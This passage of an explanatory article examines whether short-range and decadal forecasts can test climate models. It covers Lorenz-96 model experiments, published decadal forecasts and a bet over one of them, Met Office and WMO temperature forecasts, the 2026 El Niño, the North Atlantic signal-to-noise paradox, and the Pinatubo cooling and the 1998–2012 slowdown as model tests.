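They then made three imperfect forecasting models that contained only the slow variables. One was purely statistical, with linear equations fitted to past data and random noise added. The other two kept the true equations for the slow variables but replaced the fast variables with a formula and noise. The noise was white in one model, meaning independent from one step to the next, and red in the other, meaning that it persisted for a while, as the influence of the real fast variables does.

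Each model produced 40-member ensembles of about 15 days from 300 starting states. Separately, Christensen and Berner changed the forcing and compared each model's new average climate with the real one. They changed the forcing equally for all eight slow variables in one experiment, and for only one of them in another.

| Model | Forecasts | Response to a push on all eight | Response to a push on one |
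|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Reliable | Too strong | Wrong |
| White noise | Overconfident | Too weak | About right |
| Red noise | Reliable | About right | About right |

The red-noise model fits the idea behind seamless prediction, but the other two models are exceptions. *Seamless Prediction*, an earlier talk by Christensen and Berner (2018), described the white-noise model's response as good without qualification, but it showed only the response to a push on a single variable. The white-noise model responds weakly to the uniform push because that push lines up with a single mode that decays in less than a day, and the model handles fast behaviour poorly, so in this special case a very short forecast is the right test.

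The statistical model passed the reliability test because its errors grew too quickly. Its ensemble spread out fast enough to cover the model's mistakes, and after two weeks its forecasts hardly differed from the long-term odds. Reliability alone is therefore a poor test. A better one would also check whether forecasts stay informative for as long as they should, and the statistical model would have failed it.

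The white-noise model is a counterexample to the simplest version of the "necessary" claim, that a model with unreliable forecasts must respond wrongly to forcing. Palmer and Weisheimer claim only that reliability is necessary for *confidence* in the response. Someone who had only the white-noise model's forecasts would have had little reason to trust its response, even though part of it was right. Unreliable forecasts remove one reason for trusting a projection, but they do not show that the projection is wrong or in which direction it might err.

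Comparing forecasts at different ranges can help identify the source of an error. Errors in fast modes also spoil longer forecasts, so an unreliable seasonal forecast may not be due to errors in the slow modes. If the forecasts are reliable for the first days and unreliable later, slower behaviour is the more likely cause. The ECMWF rainfall forecasts for Europe show this pattern, and Palmer and Weisheimer likewise attribute it to a model error that grows relatively slowly. But "slowly" here means over weeks. Forecasts in Lorenz's 1996 system are useful for about 15 days, which let Christensen and Berner test even its slowest behaviour. On Earth, parts of the ocean, ice and vegetation respond over decades or longer, and a seasonal forecast cannot test those responses. Christensen and Berner add that their analysis covers only the average response to a small forcing, so it does not support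 using forecasts to judge changes in droughts and floods.

### What six hours can show about clouds

The slow modes depend on fast physics. Christensen and Berner distinguish a mode, which is a pattern of variation, from a process, such as the formation of cloud droplets. A cloud forms within hours, but how clouds change as the world warms affects how quickly the planet loses extra heat. In the one-variable example, a faulty cloud formula could change k, and a forecast too short to measure k might still reveal the fault in the formula.

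Palmer's slides describe an attempt at such a test. A large experiment with altered versions of a climate model had produced some with very high climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The highest sensitivities came from versions in which rising clouds mixed in little of the surrounding air. Rodwell and Palmer made a similar change to the ECMWF model, cutting the mixing rate to a fifth, and examined the first six hours of forecasts that started from observed weather in January 2005. The processes that heat and cool the atmosphere were clearly out of balance, which counts against the altered model.

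Such a short test has the advantage that errors have little time to offset one another. In a long simulation, two faulty formulas can combine to give a realistic average climate. However, Palmer notes that the six-hour test used a different model from the experiment with the high sensitivities. Christensen and Berner think the apparent connection arises mainly because changing a formula can damage both fast and slow modes. If so, the test can detect a formula that damages both, but a formula that works in today's weather may still give the wrong change in clouds in a warmer world.

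### A finer model in place of the real future

Nobody can yet check whether adjusted projections for 2100 are more accurate than unadjusted ones. To work around this, Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, ran a Japanese atmospheric model on a grid of about 20 km and treated the result as the truth. They used the same model on a 180 km grid to represent an imperfect climate model.

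Both versions simulated 1979–2003 and 2075–2099. The coarse version also made seasonal hindcasts for every summer and winter of the earlier period, with 21 runs per season. Matsueda and colleagues compared these hindcasts with the fine version to measure their reliability for wet and dry seasons in 21 land regions. They then used the results to adjust the coarse version's probabilities for the end of the century.

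The adjusted probabilities were generally closer to those of the fine version, more so in summer than in winter. The largest improvement was for dry Mediterranean summers, where the coarse version projected strong drying and the fine version projected only a weak change. The adjustment reduced the error there by 34%.

For each region and type of season, Matsueda and colleagues chose the strength of adjustment, from zero to full, that brought the projection closest to the "true" future, which a real forecaster would not know. Since zero was an option, the chosen adjustment could never increase the error, which makes their result less impressive. The strengths themselves are more informative. The best strength was above half in most regions in summer, and full strength was best for dry Mediterranean summers.

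Even so, the seasonal forecasts may not have supplied the useful information. Pulling probabilities towards present-day values will help wherever the coarse version exaggerates the change, whatever the reason for pulling them. If reliability were a good guide, the regions with the least reliable forecasts should have improved the most, but Matsueda and colleagues found no apparent connection between a region's reliability category and its improvement. A stricter test would fix the strength of the adjustment in advance and compare the result with that of an equal adjustment for every region.

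A later study of European projections used calibration techniques from seasonal forecasting and tested them against simulations from other climate models, in place of future observations. According to a reviewer's summary in *Reply to RC2* (2020), a version that treated the effects of atmospheric circulation separately improved projections of temperature but not of rainfall, which Palmer and colleagues had used to demonstrate their method.

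Matsueda and colleagues also gave both versions of their model the same sea temperatures and sea ice, including the same ocean warming by the end of the century, to isolate fast processes in the atmosphere such as clouds and convection. The experiment can therefore show whether seasonal forecasts help predict the regional pattern of rainfall for a given amount of ocean warming, but not whether they help predict how much the oceans will warm, which largely determines the rise in global temperature.

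## How well have climate models predicted the coming one to ten years?

The best evidence comes from forecasts published before the outcome was known, but few of these cover a whole decade. The two best-known early ones, made with initialised climate models, date from 2007 and 2008. One was too high and the other too low.

### Too warm in 2007, too cold in 2008

In 2007, Smith and five colleagues at the Met Office used DePreSys, the system that Fildes and Kourentzes later tested, to predict that internal variability would offset part of the warming for a few years. They also predicted that at least half of the years after 2009 would be warmer than 1998, then the warmest year in the Hadley Centre's record.

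RealClimate's *And the winner is…* (2015) compared this forecast with temperatures up to the end of 2014. The initialised runs were slightly closer to the observations than the free-running simulations were, but for most of the period the observations were well outside the forecast's error range. RealClimate suggests that the forcing assumed after 2005 may have been too strong, which would have made both sets of runs too warm. The starting state made a visible difference for only five or six years.

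Whether at least half of the years from 2010 to 2014 were warmer than 1998 depends on the version of the data. In the Hadley Centre's figures as of 2015, only 2010 and 2014 were warmer. In the current version, which estimates temperatures for parts of the Arctic without measurements, 2013 was too.

Keenlyside, who later wrote the commentary on Fildes and Kourentzes, published a very different forecast in 2008 with four colleagues in Germany. The only observations they used to set their model's starting states were sea surface temperatures. They forecast average temperatures for two overlapping ten-year periods, November 2000 to October 2010 and November 2005 to October 2015. They expected both to be slightly cooler than 1994–2004 because natural changes in the North Atlantic and tropical Pacific would temporarily offset the warming.

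News media reported the predicted pause widely, but six climate scientists who wrote for RealClimate thought it would not happen. Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues offered to bet €2,500 on each of the two averages, with an escape clause for a large volcanic eruption or meteorite impact. They had first checked with Keenlyside's group, which said the forecast was serious and not just a methodological experiment. Rahmstorf explained that a failed forecast could damage the credibility of the whole field, so the bet was meant to show the public that climate scientists did not agree on this one. Keenlyside's group did not accept the bet.

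Anyone who trusted the warming trend could expect to win the bet without knowing the state of the oceans. By May 2008, seven and a half years of the earlier period were already over. The later period is centred eleven years after the baseline, so in the illustrative series, which warms by 0.02 °C a year, it would be 0.22 °C warmer than the baseline. The noise in the difference between two ten-year averages is only about 0.045 °C, or somewhat more if warm and cool years cluster.

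They would have won both bets. According to RealClimate, observed temperatures ended up more than 0.15 °C above the forecast. The same model's free-running simulations came much closer to the observed pattern of warming, so starting from observations had made the forecast worse. RealClimate's preferred explanation is a "coupling shock", in which holding the model's sea surface close to observations puts its ocean and atmosphere out of balance. Their adjustment when the forecast begins can then produce a false cooling. RealClimate also points out that hindcasts for two earlier periods had failed, including the one for the decade just before the forecasts.

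RealClimate was not a neutral judge of the bet, because its own writers had offered it. It also used NASA's temperature data instead of the Hadley Centre dataset that the bet had specified, although Rahmstorf told a reader that the datasets hardly differ over ten years. The warming is easy to check and not in doubt. The claim about the free-running simulations is less well supported, because RealClimate based it on maps and did not calculate a score.

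Mojib Latif, one of the forecasters, told a German newspaper in 2010 that the continued warming did not count against the study, because a few years should not carry too much weight. If the forecast proved wrong by 2015, Latif said, "I will be the last one to deny it". In 2015 Latif told RealClimate that the forecast had been an experimental product, meant mainly to shake up the scientific community. This account is hard to reconcile with what the group had said before the bet. RealClimate still praised both teams for making forecasts that could be proved wrong, but thought they should have expressed much less certainty in public.

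The forecast's error is only weak evidence against the model's long-term projection. Anyone who judged the projection by this forecast would have lost confidence in the model while its free-running simulations were doing well.

### One year ahead

The Met Office has a longer record, having forecast the global temperature of every year since 2000. *High predictive skill of global surface temperature a year ahead* (Folland and colleagues, 2013) examined the early forecasts, which were purely statistical until 2008, when the Met Office began to use initialised predictions as well. For 2000–2010, the correlation with observations was 0.74 and the typical error was 0.07 °C. In the illustrative series, a perfect trend line would have a correlation of only about 0.53 over eleven years, so the forecasts probably captured some of the year-to-year variation around the trend, though eleven years is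 a very small sample.

In January 2007 the Met Office gave a 60% chance that the year would be at least as warm as the record year of 1998, but 2007 turned out clearly cooler. The forecasts for 2000–2010 were also 0.06 °C too warm on average, which Folland and colleagues attribute mainly to missing Arctic data in the observations.

Recent forecasts have been too cool. The table shows temperatures in °C above the 1850–1900 average, and the outcomes up to 2025 are WMO's figures.

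| Year | Met Office forecast | Range | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.03 | 0.91–1.15 | 1.11 | +0.08 |
| 2022 | 1.09 | 0.97–1.21 | 1.15 | +0.06 |
| 2024 | 1.46 | 1.34–1.58 | 1.55 | +0.09 |
| 2025 | 1.41 | 1.29–1.53 | 1.44 | +0.03 |
| 2026 | 1.46 | 1.34–1.58 | about 1.52 (estimate) | about +0.06 |

All five outcomes are within the forecast range. The table leaves out 2023, which was far warmer than forecast and needs separate discussion. For the last four years in the table, the average error is 0.06 °C, modestly better than the 0.08 °C for a forecast of "no change". The Met Office correctly forecast that 2025 would be cooler than 2024, but a drop after such a warm year could also have been predicted with simple arithmetic.

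Counting 2023, the forecasts were too low six years in a row. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, all six would fall on the same side about 1 time in 32. One possible reason is that the world has been warming faster than the forecasting methods allowed for.

*Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts* (Hausfather, 2025), issued in the same month as the Met Office's forecast for 2026, used a simple statistical regression on the year, the previous year's temperature, the latest month's temperature and the expected state of the Pacific from January to March. It forecast 1.41 °C for 2026, with a range of 1.27 to 1.55 °C. The Met Office's figure will probably be closer to the observed temperature, by about 0.05 °C. But the regression is still competitive, because in hindcasts back to 1970 only 1992, after the Pinatubo eruption, and 2023 fell outside its range.

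### First or second?

Forecasters still disagreed in November 2026 about whether the year would break 2024's temperature record. On 6 November, the European climate service Copernicus put the chance of equalling or beating the record at about 20%, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). On 19 November, Rohde's *October 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) put the chance of a record at about 97%.

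These figures refer to different datasets, so both could have been reasonable. Rohde's was for Berkeley Earth's dataset, and Copernicus's was for its own, ERA5. In early November, Hausfather considered a record likely in two of six datasets, unlikely in ERA5 and too close to call in the other three. He gave a 67% chance of a record in the average of all six.

November was then exceptionally warm, at 2.05 °C in ERA5, compared with 1.75 °C for October. An extra 0.3 °C in one month adds 0.025 °C to the annual average, which can change the ranking when two years are close. The newest estimate, from 2 December, puts 2026 and 2024 almost level in ERA5, both at about 1.6 °C (Hausfather, 2026, *The first month above 2C*). Since ERA5 had been the dataset least favourable to a record, 2026 is now more likely than not to rank first in the six-dataset average. The 1.52 °C in the table predates the November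 figure and may be slightly too low.

### Five years ahead

Each year's WMO update covers the following five years, and two recent periods are now complete. The 2020 edition gave a range of 0.91 to 1.59 °C for individual years from 2020 to 2024, and the 2021 edition gave 0.9 to 1.8 °C for 2021 to 2025. Every year fell within the range given for it, but this is only weak evidence of skill because the ranges are wide and the two periods share four years.

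The updates also give the chance that at least one of the five years will exceed 1.5 °C. This chance was 20% in the 2020 edition, 40% in 2021, 48% in 2022 and 66% in 2023. The year 2024 exceeded 1.5 °C and belongs to all four periods, so the outcome of all four forecasts was determined by one warm year, which is far too little evidence to judge their reliability.

In the May 2026 edition, WMO gives a 91% chance that at least one year from 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, and a 75% chance that the five-year average will. It gives a less than 1% chance of a year above 2 °C. November's 2.05 °C is consistent with this, because one month can be much further above the trend than a whole year.

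WMO expresses high confidence in the forecasts of annual global temperature because their hindcasts show "very high skill". Much of that skill comes from the warming trend. WMO is more cautious about other quantities. For example, it expects unusually wet winters in south-eastern Europe from 2026 to 2030 but notes that predictions of rainfall there have low skill.

### The El Niño of 2026

El Niño is a stricter test because the warming trend is little help in predicting it. The 2026 event began in June, and by September it had broken the monthly record for Niño 3.4, the Pacific index region. Models had suggested an El Niño about six months before it began, but its exceptional strength became apparent only in spring.

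In December 2025 Hausfather noted that models increasingly pointed to an El Niño late in 2026. The Watchers (2025), a natural hazards website, reported warm water below the surface of the Pacific, weakening trade winds, and moderate confidence in El Niño conditions by mid-2026. The climate scientist James Hansen had already assumed an El Niño when he predicted that the warmest twelve-month period ending in 2027 would average about 1.7 °C.

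Official forecasters were more cautious. On 8 January 2026 the US agency NOAA gave a 75% chance that La Niña would end by March and saw growing chances of El Niño after that. It warned that models are less accurate when they forecast through the northern spring. Spring is the most difficult season to forecast through because small disturbances in the tropical Pacific can grow quickly then, and a January forecast for later in the year has to cover it.

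A statistical method did worse. *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* (2026), published in February, looks for growing similarity between air temperatures in different parts of the Pacific, which typically appears in the calendar year before an El Niño. It gave El Niño only a 37.5% chance of beginning in 2026. This single miss does not discredit the method, because the forecast did not rule out El Niño.

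By April, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a much clearer forecast. Its runs put September temperatures in the Niño 3.4 region between about 1.7 and 3.3 °C above average, according to ECMWF's *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?*. An El Niño needs only about 0.5 °C, so even the coolest run implied a strong event. The observed value was 2.84 °C (Keating 2026, *‘Simply staggering’*), so ECMWF had successfully forecast, five months ahead, an event near or beyond the limit of earlier experience.

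The predicted peak may prove too high. In early November, 656 runs of 14 models gave an average peak of about 4 °C, more than a degree above the previous record, and ten of the models showed it occurring in December. But according to Hausfather's December article, the region in November was only about half a degree above the previous monthly record and no warmer than in October. It would have to warm considerably in December to reach the predicted peak.

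Free-running simulations had no information about any of this. NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026) reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler checked when 45 climate models first showed a month above 2 °C. The midpoint was 2034, eight years after it happened. Much of the gap is probably due to the El Niño. Hausfather estimates that November was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, whereas the warmest months of earlier very strong events were 0.35 to 0.45 °C above it. Faster warming than the models projected could explain some of the rest, but the date of a single extreme month is a poor measure of the warming rate.

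### What remains without the warming trend?

Hindcasts supply far more cases, but have the drawbacks of tuning, overlapping periods and drift correction. Delgado-Torres and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Model Forecast Quality Assessment of CMIP6 Decadal Predictions*, evaluated all the CMIP6 hindcasts then available. They found high skill for temperature in most of the world and much less for rainfall. Averaging the models was a sensible choice. The best single model usually did better for a given region and quantity, but nobody knows for certain in advance which model that will be.

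Comparing the initialised predictions with free-running simulations is more revealing, because those simulations already contain the warming. The initialised predictions did better for global temperature and for temperature in some ocean and land regions, but they improved rainfall forecasts in fewer places. In many regions, therefore, much of the apparent skill comes from forcing and would be there without any measurement of the ocean's current state.

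In *Robust skill of decadal climate predictions*, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for the remaining skill with a much larger ensemble than earlier studies, concentrating on averages over years 2 to 9 after the start. They also argued that comparing how well initialised and free-running simulations correlate with observations is a weak way to detect the benefit of a starting state, because both kinds of simulation share the same forced response.

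Their alternative removes whatever the free-running average can explain and then tests the rest:

observed remainder = observation − part explained by free runs

forecast remainder = initialised forecast − part explained by free runs

r = correlation between the two remainders

In the illustrative series, predicting half the variance of the noise raises the ordinary correlation only from 0.92 to 0.96, but it raises the correlation between the remainders from 0 to 0.71 (√0.5).

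In such tests, starting from observations improves temperature forecasts for most of a decade in the North Atlantic south of Greenland, where temperature depends partly on slow changes in ocean currents. In the tropical Pacific, most of the benefit is gone after about a year, because models usually can't predict El Niño much further ahead. The benefit for land temperature is patchy. For rainfall, one of the better results is for summer in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, because rainfall there responds to differences in temperature between parts of the Atlantic and other oceans.

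These results also depend on how researchers remove the trend. Subtracting a straight line leaves in the effects of volcanic eruptions and changes in aerosols, which a model can reproduce without starting from observations. Subtracting the average of free-running simulations removes those effects only if the model responds to them correctly. For surface temperature beyond the first two years, the skill that remains after removing the trend is usually a small part of the total, with the North Atlantic as the main exception.

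### Forecasts that match reality better than they match each other

The large ensembles also produced an odd result for winters around the North Atlantic. Weather in these winters depends strongly on the North Atlantic Oscillation, a variation in the difference in air pressure between the regions around Iceland and the Azores. When the difference is large, strong westerly winds bring mild, wet winters to northern Europe, and when it is small, winters there tend to be colder and drier.

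*Skillful long-range prediction of European and North American winters* (Scaife et al., 2014) reports hindcasts of twenty winters, with 24 runs for each. The ensemble average had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed North Atlantic Oscillation, although the individual runs disagreed so much that the model appeared to have little ability to predict it. The average predicted the real winter better than it predicted another run of the same model, a result researchers call the signal-to-noise paradox.

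Eade and colleagues (2014) measured it with a ratio:

ratio of predictable components = correlation with observations / (σ_signal / σ_total)

σ_signal is the standard deviation of the average of a very large ensemble from one winter to the next, and σ_total is that of the individual runs. The fraction in brackets is the correlation that the ensemble average would have with one more run of the model. If the real world behaved like another run, the ratio would be 1. When it is greater than 1, the real world appears more predictable than the model.

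Suppose that only 4% of the variance in a model's winters is predictable signal. The fraction in brackets is then √0.04, or 0.2. If the signal is right but too weak, a very large ensemble might still have a correlation of 0.6 with reality, which makes the ratio 3. Smaller ensembles do worse because their averages still contain noise:

| Runs averaged | Correlation with reality | Correlation with another run |
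|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A researcher with ten runs could conclude that winters are barely predictable, when the main problem is that the model's signal is too faint to see in so few runs. The ensemble is also underconfident, whereas ensembles are usually overconfident. After forecasters scale up the signal to a realistic size, the runs are more spread out around their average than the error in that average justifies.

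*North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (Smith and colleagues, 2020) concluded that, over periods of several years, models underestimate the predictable signal in the North Atlantic Oscillation by about a factor of ten. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so forecasters need about a hundred times as many runs to find a signal that is ten times too weak. To make better use of the runs they had, Smith and colleagues scaled up the average forecast of the oscillation and kept only the runs in which the oscillation was close to that scaled-up forecast. This greatly improved hindcasts of winter climate in Europe and eastern North America.

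The paradox suggests that models get the direction of some atmospheric changes right but not their strength. If the same fault weakens the models' atmospheric response to greenhouse gases, projections of regional wind and rainfall may understate the changes ahead. Short-range forecasts would then have helped to find an error in long-term projections. The fault would imply little about global average temperature, for which the forced signal is large and the models show no comparable problem.

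Researchers dispute how large the effect is. With twenty winters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.83, and at the lower end there would be hardly any paradox in the example above. Weisheimer and colleagues (2019) examined hindcasts of winters throughout the twentieth century in *How confident are predictability estimates of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation?* and found that the results depended strongly on the period. The apparent paradox can therefore grow or vanish over several decades, perhaps by chance.

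The cause of the paradox is also unsettled. Hardiman and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal-to-noise ratios in climate predictions* that simulated storms do too little to reinforce shifts in the winds. Strommen and Palmer (2019) suggested that simulated weather patterns do not persist long enough. Other proposed causes are weak simulated links between the ocean and the atmosphere, or between the tropics and the North Atlantic. Some of these faults would also weaken the simulated response to greenhouse gases, but others might affect only the forecasts, so the paradox alone does not justify scaling up every regional projection.

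### Choosing runs that resemble the present

Researchers can also forecast the next few years using existing free-running simulations. They search a large collection of runs for states that resemble the present one, called analogues, and use what happened next in those runs as the forecast. Among hundreds of runs, a few will by chance be in roughly the right phase of El Niño or La Niña at any given time.

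Mahmood and colleagues (2022) took more than 200 CMIP6 runs and, for each start date, kept those whose ocean temperature patterns in the preceding years were most like the observed pattern. They describe this method as a "poor man's initialized prediction system". The selected runs predicted the following ten to twenty years better than the full set did. Over the first ten years, they were about as skilful as the initialised hindcasts, and they predicted temperature better in parts of the Pacific and on some neighbouring land.

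The method avoids drift, needs almost no new computing time, and can extend the forecast past ten years without switching to another set of runs. But a close match for the entire world is practically impossible to find, so researchers have to decide which regions matter most. They can make that choice look good by trying many alternatives on the same few decades.

In *Multi-year-to-decadal temperature prediction using a machine learning model-analog framework*, Fernandez and Barnes (2025) use a neural network that learns, for each target region and forecast range, a map of weights showing where a good match between observations and model states is most useful. The method applies these weights to the observed temperatures and to a library of states from CMIP6 models, finds the closest matches and uses their later temperatures as the forecast. Fernandez and Barnes report better results than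 with ordinary analogues or initialised decadal predictions. The map also shows which regions influenced the forecast, which makes the method easier to check than a network that produces only a number.

Other researchers are selecting climate simulations to join seasonal and decadal forecasts, which usually come from separate systems and can contradict each other where they meet. *Seamless seasonal to multi-annual predictions of temperature and standardized precipitation index by constraining transient climate model simulations* (2025) uses existing simulations to make a continuous forecast from the coming season to several years ahead.

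Selecting runs brings the short-term test closer to long-term projections, because the same runs can supply both the predictions and the projections. But the selected runs may predict well either because they have the right phase of internal variability or because they come from models whose warming up to the start date was closest to the observed warming. Only the second reason would be evidence about the forced response. Researchers can separate the two by selecting runs from a single model with identical forcing, since those runs differ only in their internal variability.

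## Which short-term departures from the trend did models anticipate, and which did they miss?

Global temperature fell sharply in 1992 and slightly in 2008, rose unusually slowly from about 1998 to 2012, and jumped in 2023. All four episodes have featured in arguments about climate models, but they had different causes. When a model and the observations disagree over a few years, the gap has up to three parts:

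observed − modelled = effect of wrong forcing + effect of wrong response + difference in internal variability

Modelled and observed temperatures can differ for three main reasons. Modellers may supply too much or too little aerosol, sunlight or greenhouse gas. The model may warm or cool too much or too little for the forcing it receives. Natural variability, mostly the timing of El Niños and La Niñas, may also differ between the model and the real world. Errors in the temperature record can add a little to the difference. Each episode shows only the total difference, so researchers need other evidence to work out how much each cause contributed.

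### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and left sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere that reflected sunlight. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast the resulting cooling before most of it had happened. It predicted that the cooling would begin late in 1991, outweigh a developing El Niño by the middle of 1992 and peak late that year, or in 1993 if the El Niño delayed it, and that record warmth would return in the later 1990s. The predicted cooling was about half a degree, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in the journal *Science*. In June 1992, before the outcome was known, The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* quoted Hansen as calling the eruption "an acid test" of the ability to simulate climate.

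The model that Hansen's group used to simulate the effects of Pinatubo's eruption was crude even then. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), which Hansen co-wrote, describes its physics as dating from the early 1980s. The model had nine layers and grid boxes of 8 by 10 degrees, and its ocean currents could not change, so the eruption could not affect El Niño. Hansen's group had used the same model for greenhouse predictions in 1988. From measurements presented in September 1991, they estimated that Pinatubo's forcing would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón in 1982, and they averaged two runs of the model.

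After Mount Pinatubo erupted, the surface cooled roughly as predicted. Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the cooling reached up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere put the coldest point about 18 months after the eruption, near the end of 1992. Record warmth returned by 1998, helped by a very strong El Niño. The northern continents were warmer in the two winters after the eruption than the model had predicted, and Sato and colleagues also found that the modelled surface cooling was somewhat too large.

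This was a fair test even though the model wasn't given the state of the Pacific in 1991. Modellers put the aerosols into every run at the correct date, so averaging the runs doesn't remove the drop in temperature. Nobody had predicted the eruption, but the forecast was conditional on the amount of aerosol, just as a projection is conditional on emissions. The signal was also large. According to *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume on the eruption, the aerosol forcing in 1991–93 was stronger than the opposing effect of either El Niño or human greenhouse gases. A drop of 0.4 or 0.5 °C is four or five times the usual year-to-year noise, so a model that did not respond to the aerosols would clearly have failed.

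Forecasts that started before Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, such as those from DePreSys, could not have anticipated the cooling that followed, however well they represented the ocean. They missed it because their inputs did not include the eruption's forcing, so these errors can't be used to judge how a model responds to that forcing.

The test measures the size of the response much less precisely. Sato and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.05 to 0.1 °C even for the average cooling after five large eruptions, because other fluctuations obscure it. They also point out that the response to a brief forcing depends only weakly on a model's climate sensitivity. To see why, consider the one-variable example from the discussion of fast and slow responses, and suppose an eruption cools the planet by 0.25 °C a year for two years. A model in which anomalies last 20 years on average will have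 cooled by 0.48 °C, and one in which they last 10 years by 0.45 °C, although the first would eventually respond twice as strongly to a steady forcing.

### Switching off the water vapour

Ten years later, researchers used the Pinatubo eruption to test water vapour feedback. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so in climate models this feedback roughly doubles the warming from carbon dioxide. It should also amplify cooling, because cooler air holds less water vapour and traps less heat.

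In 2002 Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, made three pairs of five-year runs starting in January 1991, with the volcanic aerosols included in only one run of each pair. They compared the runs with satellite data and found that the aerosols changed the flow of sunlight and heat by about the right amount, so an error in that effect was unlikely to explain any mismatch between the model and observations. Then they repeated the experiment with a version of the model in which changes in water vapour did not affect how much heat escaped to space.

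| June 1991 to December 1995 | Average cooling, °C |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30 |
| Observed, with the effect of El Niño removed | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.31 |
| Model without water vapour feedback | 0.19 |

The feedback made the modelled cooling about 60% larger, and without it the model could not match the observations. A different feedback, perhaps from clouds, could have produced the same extra cooling. But satellites showed the air drying by about 3% when the cooling peaked, as in the model. Drying high in the atmosphere has the greatest effect on how much heat escapes, and Soden and colleagues checked it with a satellite channel that is sensitive to humidity there. Without drying, the temperature measured in that channel would have fallen by about 0.8 °C, more than twice the observed drop.

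The large effect of the feedback seems to conflict with the weak dependence on sensitivity that Sato and colleagues describe. Differences in how the models represent the ocean probably explain much of this. Soden's model had only a surface layer, which recovers within a few years, whereas heat could spread into deeper water in the earlier model. If anomalies last four years in one model and two in another, the same two-year forcing cools the first by 0.39 °C and the second by 0.32 °C, a much larger difference than before.

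The experiment is good evidence for water vapour feedback, but it doesn't validate a model's whole response to greenhouse gases, because the clouds in Soden's model were prescribed and could not react to the cooling. Soden and colleagues also caution that volcanic aerosols are an imperfect substitute for greenhouse gases, because the two affect the climate in different ways.

### The La Niña dip of 2007–2008

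The next episode was a La Niña that developed in the second half of 2007 and lasted until about the middle of 2008. It had almost nothing to do with forcing. On average, 2008 was roughly 0.1 °C cooler than 2007, and it was the coolest year since 2000.

The average of the free-running simulations had no dip in 2008 because their La Niñas fall in different years. The miss came entirely from the timing of internal variability. It isn't evidence against the models, because their individual runs do produce such drops.

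The Met Office anticipated the 2008 dip in temperature only after La Niña had begun. It had missed the onset, forecasting that 2007 would probably be the warmest year on record. In January 2008 it forecast that the year would be the coolest since 2000, at 0.37 °C above the 1961–1990 average. The actual figure was about 0.31 °C.

In public debate, people cited the dip as evidence that global warming had stopped or even reversed. In February 2008 the technology website DailyTech reported a fall of 0.65 to 0.75 °C within a year, enough to cancel nearly all the warming of the previous century. The figures compared two extremes, an exceptionally warm January 2007 at the end of an El Niño and January 2008 near the peak of La Niña.

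Armstrong's bet on "no change" began in January 2008, during a La Niña, and two more followed between 2010 and 2012. La Niñas temporarily lower global temperatures, which helps to explain why "no change" was usually the closer forecast in the first five years.

### The slowdown of about 1998 to 2012

A single cool year is easy to explain, but by 2012 critics could point to fifteen years with little warming. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers, three researchers at Canadian institutions, compared the observations with 117 runs of 37 models from CMIP5, the round of experiments before CMIP6. They used simulated temperatures only from places that also had measurements, so gaps in the observations could not bias the comparison. Curry (2013), in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, a blog post with the same title as their paper, quotes the results:

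| Period | Observed, °C per decade | Model average, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2012 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |

They estimated that chance would produce such a mismatch only once in 500 years, if successive twenty-year periods are independent. Five hundred years contain 25 such periods, so the chance for any one period is about 4%. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers say in a 2014 conference abstract, *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, that statistical tests make internal variability an unlikely explanation.

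The gap is 0.16 °C per decade in both periods, but it is harder to attribute to noise in the longer one. If the noise is like that in the illustrative series, the gap is 1.8 to 2.7 standard errors over fifteen years and 2.6 to 4.1 over twenty, depending on how persistent the noise is. Public debate concentrated on the period from 1998, which starts with an exceptionally warm El Niño year. The twenty-year period avoids that warm start, but it begins in 1993, when Pinatubo was still cooling the planet. A model that exaggerated that cooling would also exaggerate the recovery, and therefore the trend.

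Fyfe and colleagues statistically estimated the effects of El Niño, eruptions and atmospheric circulation, and found that removing them did not eliminate the gap between modelled and observed warming. They still considered several causes possible, including errors in the aerosol or solar forcing, excessive sensitivity in the models and an unusual episode of internal variability. They also found that the same models reproduced the rate of warming from 1900 to 2012, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *PCIC science brief* (2013) notes.

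### Giving the models the right Pacific

Several groups then examined what models simulated when the tropical Pacific behaved as it had in reality. Kosaka and Xie (2013), in *Recent global-warming hiatus tied to equatorial Pacific surface cooling*, ran an American model freely ten times. In ten more runs with the same forcing, they continually pulled sea surface temperatures in the central and eastern tropical Pacific towards their observed values. This region covers only 8.2% of the Earth's surface, and the rest of the simulated climate could develop freely.

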